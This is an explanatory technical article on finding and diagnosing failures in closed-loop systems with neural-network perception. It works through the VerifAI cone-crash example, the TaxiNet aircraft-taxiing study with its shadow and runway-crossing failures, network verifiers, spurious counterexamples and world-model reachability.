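# Explaining the failures that formal verification tools find in systems with neural network perception

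## What is a counterexample when a system sees through a neural network?

A self-driving car, or an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, has to work out from sensor data where it is and what is in its way. Engineers commonly use a neural network for this, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The network is the system's perception component, which turns camera images or other sensor data into labels ("traffic cone") or estimates ("20 metres away"). A controller uses those outputs to choose a steering angle or a braking force, and the physical machine, which control engineers call the plant, responds. The car's movement changes the next camera image, so an error on one image can alter every image that follows. Perception, controller and plant connected in this way form a closed-loop system.

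Formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies and checks systems mathematically, has a standard procedure for checking whether such a system is safe. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verification tool that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do. The tool reports whether the system meets the specification. If it doesn't, the tool typically supplies a counterexample, which is a concrete input, scene or run that violates the specification. Some tools also supply a proof when the system meets the specification, and the proof covers every behaviour that the two models allow.

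Proofs of that kind are hard to get for a system with a camera and a large network, so engineers often turn to falsification, a search for counterexamples that usually works by simulation. Seshia and colleagues still count this as verification in a broad sense, because the tool checks each run against a formal specification. But the search is best-effort, so finding no counterexamples does not prove that none exist. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the toolkit of that name, reports a test of a learned controller that balances a pole on a cart, in which 38 of 1,000 randomly sampled configurations failed. If 3.8% is the true failure rate, a search that tries only 20 random configurations has about a 46% chance (0.962²⁰) of missing every failure.

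A counterexample is a single run that shows the simulated system violating its requirement, and other people can rerun it. The annual competition for falsification tools relies on this. Entrants submit the inputs they found, and the organisers check that each one falsifies the requirement (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). However, none of the competition's benchmark models includes a camera, so its results provide little evidence about systems with perception.

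The example from here on is a crash from the VerifAI paper. Dreossi and colleagues simulated a car whose lane is blocked by traffic cones with a disabled car behind them. The controller follows the lane using conventional line detection, while a neural network estimates the distance to the cones. When the estimate drops below 15 metres, the car changes lane, then resumes lane-following. In one scene the search found, the disabled car was orange. The network detected the orange car instead of the cones, and the car started changing lanes too early, did not finish, and crashed.

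### Specifying the system instead of the image

The network should report a cone exactly when the image contains one. To check this formally, someone would have to define in terms of pixel values which images contain a cone. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, and a cone can appear in it at any size, tilted, half hidden, in shade or against an orange background. Nobody knows how to write that definition for cones or for cars. An engineer who could write it could use it as the detector instead of the network. Seshia, Desai and colleagues consider such a specification very hard, if not impossible, for any task that mimics human perception (*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*).

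Engineers can write weaker requirements about pixels that network verifiers can check, for instance that no small change to a given image may alter the network's output. But meeting such a requirement doesn't show whether the original output was right, or whether a wrong one would do any harm. Mislabeling a parked car on the far side of the road, for example, may have no effect on the drive.

Tools such as VerifAI therefore take their specification from the behaviour of the whole system. For an automatic braking system, Seshia, Desai and colleagues write it as

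G [ AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ ]

where G means "at all times", x_AV and x_env are the positions of the autonomous vehicle and of an object near it, and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula contains no pixels and makes no reference to the network. In a simulator it is also easy to evaluate, because the simulator holds the true position of every object. The specification in the cone example is of the same type: a formula in metric temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold and when, which requires the car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot while changing lanes.

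The tool alters semantic features of the scene rather than individual pixels. These are properties that a person can name, such as the colour of a car, its distance or the time of day. All combinations of values for the chosen features make up the semantic feature space. A renderer turns each point *s* in that space into an image *x* = *R*(*s*), which is the network's input, so every failure found corresponds to a scene that somebody can describe. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (2020), a study of a camera-guided aircraft, adds that such failures could easily arise in the real world, unlike pixel-level adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate alterations. That argument holds only to the extent that the renderer's images resemble real ones. The search also cannot find failures that depend on varying features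 left out of the space.

### The robustness value

A verdict of "safe" or "crashed" alone can't guide a search, so falsification tools also compute a robustness value, which measures how far a run is from violating its specification. In the simplest case, *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) converts the requirement "the distance to the obstacle is always greater than δ" into the smallest value of (distance − δ) during the run.

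Suppose that the required distance is 2 metres and that the simulator records these (invented) distances:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 9.0 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Distance − 2 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.1 |

The robustness value of the run is the smallest entry in the bottom row, −0.6. A negative value means a violation. A run with a minimum distance of 2.3 metres has a value of +0.3, so it passes, but a search that tries small variations on it is more likely to find a crash than one that starts from a run with a value of 6.

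The score helps guide the search but describes the failure poorly. It depends on one instant, so two runs that both score −0.6 can have gone wrong in quite different ways. When a specification joins two requirements with "and", as the one for the cones does, the score is usually the lower of the two values, which alone does not identify the broken requirement. Sometimes the score is only true or false, as in VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* when an image classifier is tested without a car around it.

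### How VerifAI searches

VerifAI, an open toolkit developed at the University of California, Berkeley, searches a semantic feature space for violations and analyses those it finds. Given a description of the possible scenes, it repeatedly picks one, simulates it, scores the run and stores any failures.

The user can describe the scenes by listing features with their ranges or by writing a program in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language for describing distributions over scenes. Dreossi and colleagues used Scenic to recreate a real accident in which a human driver turning left hit a self-driving car at an intersection, while two lanes of stopped traffic blocked the view of both. A few lines of code place the two moving cars at random points along the middle of their lanes, shift a blocking car sideways by up to half a metre and put another one 5 to 8 metres behind it. Each run of the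 program produces a different scene that fits the description and meets any constraints the user has added.

A sampler picks the next scene. Passive samplers ignore the results of earlier simulations. Examples are uniform random sampling and Halton sequences, which spread points evenly over the space. Cross-entropy sampling and Bayesian optimisation are active, meaning that they use the earlier scores. Cross-entropy sampling shifts the distribution it draws from towards scenes that scored badly, while Bayesian optimisation keeps a statistical estimate of the score across the space and tries the most promising points. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a language model as the sampler. The prompt contains the ten most recent inputs with their robustness values, the model proposes one new input, and the process stops when the new input's robustness value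 is negative.

The choice of sampler affects which failures an engineer can study later. According to Dreossi and colleagues, passive samplers are suited to producing diverse failures, while active samplers efficiently produce similar ones. If a sampler returns fifty near-copies of one crash, part of what looks like a strong pattern may come from the sampler.

VerifAI sends the chosen scene to a separate simulator, which runs the closed loop and returns the trajectory. A monitor then computes the score. Because VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, it can work with many simulators and with arbitrary controller code, but the search doesn't show what happened inside the network. If the run violates the specification, VerifAI adds it to the error table, which has one counterexample per row and one feature per column. This table is the starting point for finding what the failures have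 in common. Runs that pass can go into a second, safe table, but the sample configuration in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* leaves that option off, so an engineer who copies it will have no passing scenes to compare with the failing ones.

### One crash as scene, image and trace

The orange-car crash exists in three forms, and each of them supports different conclusions.

Described as a scene, a counterexample is a row of feature values. Dreossi and colleagues varied every object's position and orientation, the colour of the disabled car, and the cruising speed and reaction time of the approaching car. They do not print the values for the crash, but VerifAI's documentation gives ranges for a scene of this kind: cruising speed from 10 to 20, reaction time from 0.7 to 1.0, and three colour components from 0.5 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.75 and from 0 to 0.5. An invented example within those ranges is speed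 14, reaction time 0.8 and colour (0.95, 0.5, 0.05), which is orange if the components are red, green and blue. With such a row, an engineer can recreate the scene and change one entry at a time. The row does not include the network's output or the moment the car began to turn, and it cannot show that orange is special. If the components are red, green and blue, the ranges also exclude blue, white and black cars, so a search within them could not test whether a blue car would have been safe.

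When the crash is presented as an image, it is a dash camera frame showing orange cones in front of an orange car. The great advantage of an image is that it immediately suggests a hypothesis, and anyone who looks at this one will suspect the colour. But the frame does not show whether the network's output depended on the colour, the outline of the car or something in the background that no person would notice. It also captures only one moment of a run that lasts many seconds, so it does not show whether the error at that moment mattered.

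The trace of the crash is a set of signals over time: the true distance to the cones, the estimated distance, the speed, the position in the lane, and the controller's current mode. Seshia's slides on this case study give a true distance of 30 and a network estimate of 14.5 (the slides print no unit, but the 15-metre trigger suggests metres). Because the estimate was below 15, the controller began its lane change at about twice the intended distance. The trace shows this order of events but not why the network estimated 14.5.

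The paper's two versions show how much depends on the trace. In a preprint, Dreossi and colleagues wrote that the network could not detect cones with an orange car behind them, so the lane change began too late and the car hit the disabled vehicle. In the published version, the lane change begins too early. Both versions have nearly the same caption, which attributes the failure to the orange vehicle in the background. The scene and the image are compatible with either account, but Seshia's two distances fit only the published one.

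### Four meanings of "explaining" a counterexample

An engineer who asks why the car crashed may want any of four things, and a method that provides one often provides none of the others.

Seshia and colleagues suggest using fault-localisation techniques from formal methods to decide whether the learned component was responsible when a whole system fails. In the cone example, the network is the obvious place to look for the fault because its distance was wrong by half. But Seshia's slides also note that a speed below 15 violated the controller's assumptions, and they list retraining the network on the counterexample images and redesigning the controller as possible repairs. A system can fail because its perception was wrong, or because its controller could not handle an error that its designers should have expected.

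A single crash does not show how widespread a problem is, so engineers also need a description of the class of scenes that fail. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia worked on a related system that brakes for cones. They searched for counterexamples, adjusted the controller and searched again. The second search found only a few, and in all of them the disabled car and the cones had similar colours. An engineer can use this description, which covers more than one scene, to choose which scenes to test next, but it only describes what the failures have in common.

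The third thing is the pixels or regions of the image that the network's wrong output depended on. For the orange car, this would mean finding out whether the false detection depended on the painted bodywork, an edge, or a patch of road. The answer concerns one output of one component, and it can be correct even if that output had no effect on the drive.

Finally, a claim about the cause of a failure is counterfactual. Saying that the car crashed because the other car was orange means that it would not have crashed if the other car had been a different colour and everything else had stayed the same. Seshia and colleagues describe this kind of reasoning as an established way to explain failures in formal methods. Testing the claim requires changing one feature while holding the others fixed and seeing whether the failure changes. In a simulator, that means repainting the car and running the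 same scene again. The VerifAI paper attributes the crash to the orange vehicle but reports no such run.

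## How does an investigation get from a failure to its cause?

TaxiNet is an experimental prototype that steers an aircraft along a runway by camera. Boeing developed it for a research project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI to find failures in TaxiNet, looked for patterns in them, tested one explanation by experiment and then retrained the network.

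### The aircraft and its two requirements

A forward-facing camera on the right wing supplies the images. The network estimates the cross-track error (the plane's distance to the left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the plane's direction and the centreline) from each image. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. The flight simulator X-Plane moves the plane accordingly and renders the next image.

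Boeing's main requirement was that the plane always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. With CTE for the true cross-track error, the temporal-logic formula is

G ( |CTE| ≤ 1.5 )

In many tests the plane started up to 8 metres off the centreline, where it would break this requirement at once. For those tests the authors used a weaker one:

F[0,10] G ( |CTE| ≤ 1.5 )

F[0,10] means "at some moment in the first 10 seconds", so the plane has 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and must then stay there until the 30-second run ends.

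The robustness value for the first formula is 1.5 minus the largest cross-track error of the run. For the second, the standard definition gives 1.5 minus the largest error in the last 20 seconds, because the plane may arrive as late as 10 seconds into the run. If a plane starts 6 metres out, is 1 metre out after 10 seconds and drifts to 2.1 metres near the end, its value for the second formula is 1.5 − 2.1 = −0.6, which is a violation.

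The semantic feature space had six dimensions: the plane's starting distance along the runway, starting offset from the centreline, starting angle, the type of cloud (six options), the amount of rain and the time of day. At first it also included a tyre mark on the runway, in case the network confused the mark with a painted line, but this was dropped when experiments showed that its effect was negligible.

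Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their search at known gaps in the training data. After a first round of experiments, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments. Fremont and colleagues report figures only for this copy, but say that the two rounds agreed qualitatively.

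### Over 4,000 runs and three patterns

A short Scenic program described normal operation. It drew the time uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm, gave two thirds of the runs dry weather, and placed the plane anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway, up to 8 metres off the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. These ranges were chosen so that a plane could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds, so no run failed because its starting position made success impossible.

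In over 4,000 randomly sampled runs, TaxiNet met the 10-second requirement 55% of the time. The remaining runs gave roughly 1,800 failures, and in about a fifth of these (9.1% of all runs) the plane left the runway entirely. Failures were so common that there was no need for an active sampler, which could have filled the table with near-copies of one failure.

VerifAI's table covered the passing runs as well as the failures, and the authors plotted robustness against one feature at a time.

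Time of day had a strong effect. Almost all late-morning runs passed, while in the early morning TaxiNet consistently failed to track the centreline.

The effect of clouds on TaxiNet depended on the hour. At 8 am it did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much better under stratus. The two effects partly cancel, so anyone who compared the cloud types over the whole day could have missed them.

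The plot of robustness against starting distance along the runway was nearly flat except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres. There the robustness value fell to about −30, which means the plane was more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map showed that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images the crossing obscured both the centreline and the edge markings.

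The authors consider two of these patterns easy to explain. They attribute the early-morning failures to dim light and the failures at the crossing to the obscured markings. Both explanations are plausible, but the authors report no experiment that brightened the morning images or restored the missing lines. They also attribute some failures at otherwise favourable times and places to a steep starting angle and a large starting offset, though the main text gives no figures for either.

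### The afternoon shadow

The poor results between 2 and 3 pm under clear skies were harder to explain, because the runway is bright and sharp in those images. Too much light could not be the problem, since TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time of day.

The investigators compared camera images from different hours and noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter, which would explain why they helped at 2 pm. The investigators therefore suspected that strong shadows were causing the network's errors.

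So far, the evidence showed only that the failures and the shadow occurred at the same time of day. The angle of the sun and the colour of the light change over the same hours, so either could have been the cause. To isolate the shadow's effect, the researchers wrote a second Scenic program that kept the sky clear and the plane's position fixed, and varied only the time of day. They used a Halton sequence to spread a small number of tests evenly over the day, and ran the experiment twice, once as usual and once with shadow rendering switched off in X-Plane.

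In the normal runs, performance fluctuated strongly during the afternoon. With shadows off, the fluctuations disappeared. The two sets of runs differed only in that setting, so this is good evidence that shadows caused the fluctuations, at least for that plane position. It's weaker evidence about how they did so, because the test doesn't show whether, for instance, the network's estimate followed the edge of the shadow or the shadow hid part of the centreline.

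Researchers at NASA and Boeing saw a similar pattern in an unnamed industrial partner's system, which also steers by a wing-mounted camera and estimates the same two errors. He, Yu and colleagues report in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* that the system's success rate was high from about 9 am to 1 pm and then dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to the wing's shadow but describe no run without the shadow, so their only evidence for this cause is the timing. They also report that the training images were taken at 9 am. If the shadow was out of view at that hour, the network had not been trained on images that included it.

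### True values in place of the network's estimates

The shadow test identified a property of the scene but did not settle whether the network or the controller was at fault, since a controller could be too sensitive to small errors. To find out, Fremont and colleagues disconnected the network, gave the controller the true cross-track and heading errors from the simulator, and ran the counterexamples again. Every run now met the 10-second requirement. They concluded that the network's wrong estimates caused all the failures.

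The test shows that the controller works when its inputs are perfect. It does not show how much error a more tolerant controller could have handled, which matters when engineers decide which component to change.

The clean result is also partly due to the choice of starting positions. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, made the same comparison on a later version of TaxiNet and allowed starts right up to the edge of the runway. Some of those starts failed even with perfect estimates, because a plane that is close to the edge and pointing outwards cannot turn in time.

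Fremont and colleagues describe this substitution last, after the plots and the shadow test. An engineer could just as well do it first, because it requires no theory about the failures. Doing so here would have pointed to the images from the start.

### Retraining, and what it left unsolved

The researchers then built new training sets of the same size as the original and kept the training settings unchanged. For the first, they drew random scenes from the program they had used for falsification and took one image from each. For the second, they drew the scenes with a Halton sequence. For the third, they over-represented the problem areas. Half of the scenes, instead of a fifth, started between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, around the crossing, and 35% started in the first 400 metres, where the retrained network was also weak.

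| Network | Training scenes | Met the 10-second requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's training set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random, whole runway | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | Evenly spread, whole runway | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | Weighted towards the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The difference between 82% and 83% could easily be chance in tests of this size. The drop in the share leaving the runway, from 3.9% to 0.6%, is too large for that, but the results cover only one trained network per recipe, and a second training run might have come out differently.

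Retraining on a generic set of scenes from every hour and in all kinds of weather removed the network's dependence on time of day and clouds. The shadow diagnosis explained the failure, but the retraining didn't use it. Anyone who had trained the network on a broad mixture of scenes would have fixed the problem without knowing about the shadow.

The crossing was harder to fix. Neither the generic nor the Halton network handled it well. The specialised network rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline, well outside the 1.5-metre limit. It also did worse than the other two retrained networks over the rest of the runway. The paper suggests that a larger training set might be needed, because in a set of fixed size, more scenes from the crossing mean fewer from everywhere else.

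The appendix to the full version describes another attempt to use the diagnosis that TaxiNet fails at the crossing. Fremont and colleagues enlarged the generic network's training and validation sets by 20% and trained it for 20 more passes through the data. Success rose from 82% to 85% with extra images of ordinary scenes, stayed at 82% with images from failures that VerifAI had found automatically, and fell to 73% with images of the crossing. Using the diagnosis to train on a new set had produced the best network, but using it to add images to an old set produced the worst of the retrained ones. Fremont and colleagues do not explain the difference.

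Even the best network failed 14% of the time. The paper calls that clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, but notes that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that nobody intends to deploy. It covers only one cycle of search, diagnosis and retraining.

### What the software did and what people did

VerifAI automated the search and the scoring. It can also look for patterns in the resulting table by clustering, which groups similar rows, and by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the rows vary most. The analysis used neither method because, with only six features, plots were enough to identify the failure cases.

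The researchers used the software to locate failures in the generic network after retraining. They ran about 1,200 simulations with cross-entropy sampling, one of VerifAI's active methods. By the end, it was starting 79% of its simulations between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, 16% between 1,200 and 1,400, and 5% in the first 200. The plots also showed the worst performance in these stretches, so the search automatically found what the researchers had found by eye.

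But it found a range of distances. The table has no column for "crossing" or "shadow". A clustering algorithm might have shown that many failures occurred under clear skies between 2 and 3 pm, but an engineer would still have had to look at the images. The researchers worked from the pattern to the explanation themselves. They noticed that the 2 pm result was odd, ruled out brightness by comparing it with noon, spotted the shadow, consulted the airport map, and knew that X-Plane had a setting that would test their idea. They had also chosen the six features, and without time of day among them, the afternoon failures would have looked random.

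### What later work on TaxiNet has added

Chakraborty and Bansal replaced random runs with a calculation that covers every starting position. They laid a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points over the plane's offset, distance along the runway and heading, rendered the camera image at each point, and recorded the resulting steering command from the network and controller. From these commands and the plane's equations of motion, a numerical solver computed how close the plane would come to the runway's edge from each start. That number is a robustness value for the requirement "never leave the runway", and the starts where it is zero or negative form the unsafe set.

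The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, whereas simulating a run from every starting point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. The analysis is faster because it renders each image once, rather than again for every run that passes through the same position. However, the 67.5-day estimate is for exhaustive simulation, and a guided search of the kind VerifAI offers would need far fewer runs.

An unexpectedly large unsafe region on one part of the runway led the authors to a new failure. The network had mistaken a painted strip at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the plane steered towards it and off the edge. When the authors covered the strip with a patch of runway colour, the plane taxied successfully from the same start. It also succeeded at night, when the strip was too dark to see. To check that the hidden strip explained the night-time success, they pasted the brightly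 lit strip from the morning image into the night image and dimmed it in steps. The network's position error shrank as the strip faded. On other parts of the runway, however, the darkness hid the centreline and the plane ran off.

This failure occurs only from a few precise starting positions, and random simulation needed 145 runs on average to produce it once. At that rate, 4,000 runs would contain fewer than 30 examples. Nobody would be likely to notice them on a plot with 1,800 other failures.

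The shadow effect did not reappear in the later network. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, compared morning, evening and night under clear and overcast skies. The plane's shadow was visible in the evening images but made little difference to the unsafe set. Clouds also made little difference, which they attribute to a processing step that averages the image before it reaches the network. Sensitivity to shadows therefore seems to depend on the particular trained network rather than on the task of following a centreline by camera. However, the 2024 study counted a failure only when the plane was 10 metres from the centreline, so it would have missed a shadow that pushed the plane 3 metres off course, which would have been a violation in the 2020 study.

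Chakraborty and colleagues also tried two repairs. They trained a second network to recognise images that lead to failure, and slowed the plane down whenever that network flagged one. This cut the share of unsafe starting states from 25.75% to 14.83%. Separately, they retrained TaxiNet on images from the unsafe set, which shrank the set by 20%. As in 2020, the gain was uneven. On a runway at another airport, some starting states became worse, and the retrained network still failed where a second runway merged from the right.

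Other researchers want guarantees about TaxiNet instead of examples of failure, which require a mathematical description of what the camera and network do. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces both with a table of probabilities, estimated from 11,108 test samples, for how often the network reports each position given the plane's true position. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) keeps such tables small by reducing the network's estimates to five classes of offset and three of heading. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model of the observations to check whether a small version of the network keeps the plane on the runway for 16 seconds. A taxiing benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP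 2026)* (2026) joins an image-generating network to the controller, so that four numbers replace a whole camera image. All four rely on a surrogate model, a simpler or learned substitute for the real camera or network. If such an analysis reports a violation, the fault may lie in the surrogate, and an engineer has to rule that out before looking for a cause such as a shadow or a painted strip.

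## Is the counterexample a real failure?

The TaxiNet failures were complete simulator runs that the researchers could repeat and watch. Tools that analyse whole sets of inputs mathematically can report failures that never occur in the real system. Even a crash in a good simulator may not happen on a road.

### What a network verifier returns

A network verifier checks a trained network in isolation, as a mathematical function *f*. The user supplies a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the output. A counterexample is a permitted input *x* for which *f*(*x*) breaks the condition. If the verifier finds none, it either proves that none exists or stops without an answer.

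The permitted inputs are often all the images close to one photograph. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a network estimates from a photograph that a cone is 20 metres away. The user lets every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 2, and requires the estimate to stay above 15 metres. A counterexample is then a full list of pixel values, each within 2 of the original, for which the network estimates 14.1 metres. Anyone can confirm it by feeding the list to the network.

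This counterexample is correct, but an engineer can do little with it. The altered image looks just like the photograph, so car colour, weather and position can't explain why the network fails on one and not the other. The counterexample also doesn't show which scenes are missing from the training set, or whether a camera would ever record the exact altered image.

In *Semantics and explanation* (2020), Browne and Swift trace the difficulty to the meaning of the inputs. They compare such images with a kind of explanation that works well for loan decisions: the bank refused you at an income of £30,000 and would have accepted you at £45,000. A program finds that statement by looking for the closest input *x*′ that changes the outcome:

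minimise d(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

where d measures the distance between the two inputs. Applied to an image, the same calculation gives an adversarial example. The applicant learns something because income is a quantity people understand, while the value of one pixel means almost nothing. Making the change simpler doesn't help. Researchers have changed a network's answer by altering a single pixel, and the result was still no explanation. But Browne and Swift also warn against dismissing such images as impossible, since some altered images still fooled networks after researchers had printed and photographed them. They matter to anyone who expects a deliberate attack.

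Permitting more images makes the counterexamples stranger. Cheng, Huang and colleagues report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that verification always produces counterexamples when the permitted set contains every possible combination of pixel values. They say experts reject these counterexamples because the images, which may have no texture, are so unlike anything seen in practice.

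### A learned test for "the road bends right"

Cheng and colleagues studied a network developed by Audi that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation directly from a camera image. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering to the far left when the road in the image bends to the right. The steering condition is a set of linear inequalities on the network's output, but the condition that the road bends to the right has no definition in pixels.

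They therefore trained a small additional network, an input property characteriser, to recognise right bends from labelled examples. Its input is not the image but the values of the neurons (the network's internal units) in one of the main network's last layers. Call these values *n*. Let *h*(*n*) = 1 mean that the characteriser reports a right bend, and let *g*(*n*) be the output that the remaining layers compute from *n*. The verifier then has to answer this:

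is there an *n* in *S* with *h*(*n*) = 1 and *g*(*n*) = "far left"?

The method analyzes only the last few layers, so it can handle networks that are far too large to verify whole. It considers only the neuron values in a set *S*. A set guaranteed to cover every image may be too large for a proof to succeed, so the team built *S* from values recorded on the training images, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. A monitor in the car must then check that the values stay within *S*. If a neuron ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 in training and reaches 0.7 on the road, the proof no longer applies.

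Under these conditions, they proved that the network never suggests the far left on a right bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and they suspect that the network itself is the main reason. The method also failed for some properties of the scene. A characteriser for vehicles in adjacent lanes did barely better than chance, probably because the last layers no longer carry information irrelevant to steering. A characteriser that misses some right bends also weakens the proof, because the verifier leaves those images out.

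If the verifier finds a violation, it returns a set of neuron values with the label "right bend". This is more meaningful than a list of pixels, but there may be no image that produces those values.

### How over-approximation produces false alarms

A spurious counterexample can arise even in a network with one input *x* between 0 and 1, two neurons *a* = *x* and *b* = *x*, and the output *a* − *b*, which is always 0. The requirement is that the output stay below 0.5. An analysis that records only the range of each neuron establishes only that *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1. It must therefore allow for *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives an output of 1 and breaks the requirement. This counterexample is spurious because *x* would have to be both 1 and 0.

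The analysis has over-approximated the network by including every behaviour the network has, plus some it doesn't. Proofs remain valid because they cover all the real behaviours, but an apparent violation may depend on behaviour the network doesn't have. Cheng and colleagues met the same problem in the Audi network. Recording only the minimum and maximum of each neuron was often too coarse, so they sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. In the small example that difference is always 0, and recording it removes the false alarm.

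### Distance and angle in place of pixels

Another approach gives the verifier a scene to vary instead of an image. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, examined a network *P* that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They trained a second network *G*, called a decoder, to draw the camera image for a given distance *d* and yaw angle θ (the angle between the car and the line). The training set was 10,000 images from the driving simulator AirSim, reduced to 16 × 16 black-and-white pixels. They then joined the two networks and divided the distances and angles into a grid of 400 cells. For each cell *B* the verifier tried to prove

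for all (*d*, θ) in *B*: |*P*(*G*(*d*, θ)) − *d*| < 0.25

or in words, that every estimate is within 25 centimetres of the true distance. A cell stands for infinitely many images, yet the verifier has only two input numbers to deal with instead of 256.

In about 208 hours, it proved 218 cells correct, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, such as 2.9 metres from the line at 0.15 radians (an invented example). The failures lay close to the line at negative angles and nearly 3 metres away at positive ones. An engineer can use this to collect more images from exactly those positions.

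However, the decoder may be at fault. If *G* draws the line where it would appear from 2.5 metres when *d* is 2.9, then *P* can estimate the distance shown in the image correctly and still miss *d* by 40 centimetres. The decoder's images had a structural similarity of 0.823 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical, so errors of some size are likely. An engineer could check for this error by putting the car at the same distance and angle in AirSim and giving *P* the image from there. Serrano and colleagues report no such test. The 218 proofs also depend on the decoder's accuracy.

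In a second experiment, the researchers added images in which the lane marking was broken. They let the decoder learn an extra input, *z*, to account for the break instead of measuring its width. With a tolerance of 50 centimetres, the verifier proved 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88. Each counterexample consists of a distance, an angle and a value of *z*. The value of *z* has no unit, and an engineer has to look at the generated image to learn what it means. For the image to show this clearly, the researchers had to limit the size of part of the network to stop *z* from affecting the rest of the picture.

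### Gradients through the renderer

Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, replaced the learned decoder with a renderer that calculates both the image and how each pixel would change if a feature changed slightly. Their property, semantic robustness, requires that a small change to the scene leave the network's answer unchanged. With *s* for the semantic features and *R* for the renderer, as before, a counterexample solves

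minimise ‖Δ*s*‖ subject to *f*(*R*(*s* + Δ*s*)) ≠ *f*(*R*(*s*))

This is the loan calculation again, now with features that have names. The chain rule makes the search efficient:

∂loss/∂*s* = ∂loss/∂*x* · ∂*x*/∂*s*

The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. The network provides the derivative of the loss with respect to the image's pixels, and the renderer provides the derivative of the pixels with respect to an object's position and orientation. The product of these derivatives shows which way to turn or move the object to make the answer worse. Existing algorithms for attacking pixels then need few changes to work on scenes.

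In one street scene, changing the positions, orientations and colours of the cars made a detector miss a grey car directly ahead. In tests on rendered objects, the accuracy of the image classifier VGG-16 fell from 98.6% to between 48.5% and 65.7%, depending on the attack. Accuracy on buses fell to zero under all three attacks, while accuracy on aeroplanes stayed above 80%.

Sampling rotations without gradients was enough to find failures here. Random rotations of up to 0.75 radians (43 degrees) reduced accuracy to 58.2%, and rotations from a Halton sequence over the same range lowered it further than any of the attacks did. Even with random rotations of at most 17 degrees, the model classified only 4% of buses correctly, so the weakness with buses doesn't depend on the attack algorithm.

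Each counterexample from this method is an actual image with the network's actual answer, so none is an artefact of over-approximation. However, a camera might not record a similar image. The definition compares two answers regardless of which is right, so a change that corrects a wrong answer counts as a violation. "Small" is also hard to define when one feature is an angle and another a colour, and Jain and colleagues concede that a single measure of distance may not suit all features. The method requires a renderer and a description of the scene. Engineers who have only photographs can edit those with diffusion models instead.

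### World models in place of the camera

The methods so far examine one image at a time. More recent work verifies the closed loop by replacing the camera with a world model, which here means a network that generates the camera image for a given state, such as a distance and a speed.

The verifier in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from a cell of initial states. It calculates bounds on the images those states can produce, then on the controller's actions, then on the next states, and so on for 20 steps. These bounds form a tube that contains every run of the surrogate system that starts in the cell. The verifier then uses the tube to calculate a lower and an upper bound on the robustness value. If the lower bound is at least zero, every start in the cell is safe, and if the upper bound is negative,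 every start fails.

One of their systems is a car braking behind a stopped vehicle. The car must never collide and must end no more than 3.5 metres away, so its robustness value is either the minimum distance during the run or 3.5 minus the final distance, whichever is smaller. Suppose the bounds on this value for a cell are −0.4 and +0.6. Then the cell is undecided, and nobody has found a failure in it. It may contain both safe and unsafe starts, or it may be entirely safe but have a tube too wide to prove it. Splitting the cell can help in both cases. For a pole-balancing system, splitting cells in every dimension left 21.88% of the initial states undecided, while the team's method of choosing where to split left 8.18%.

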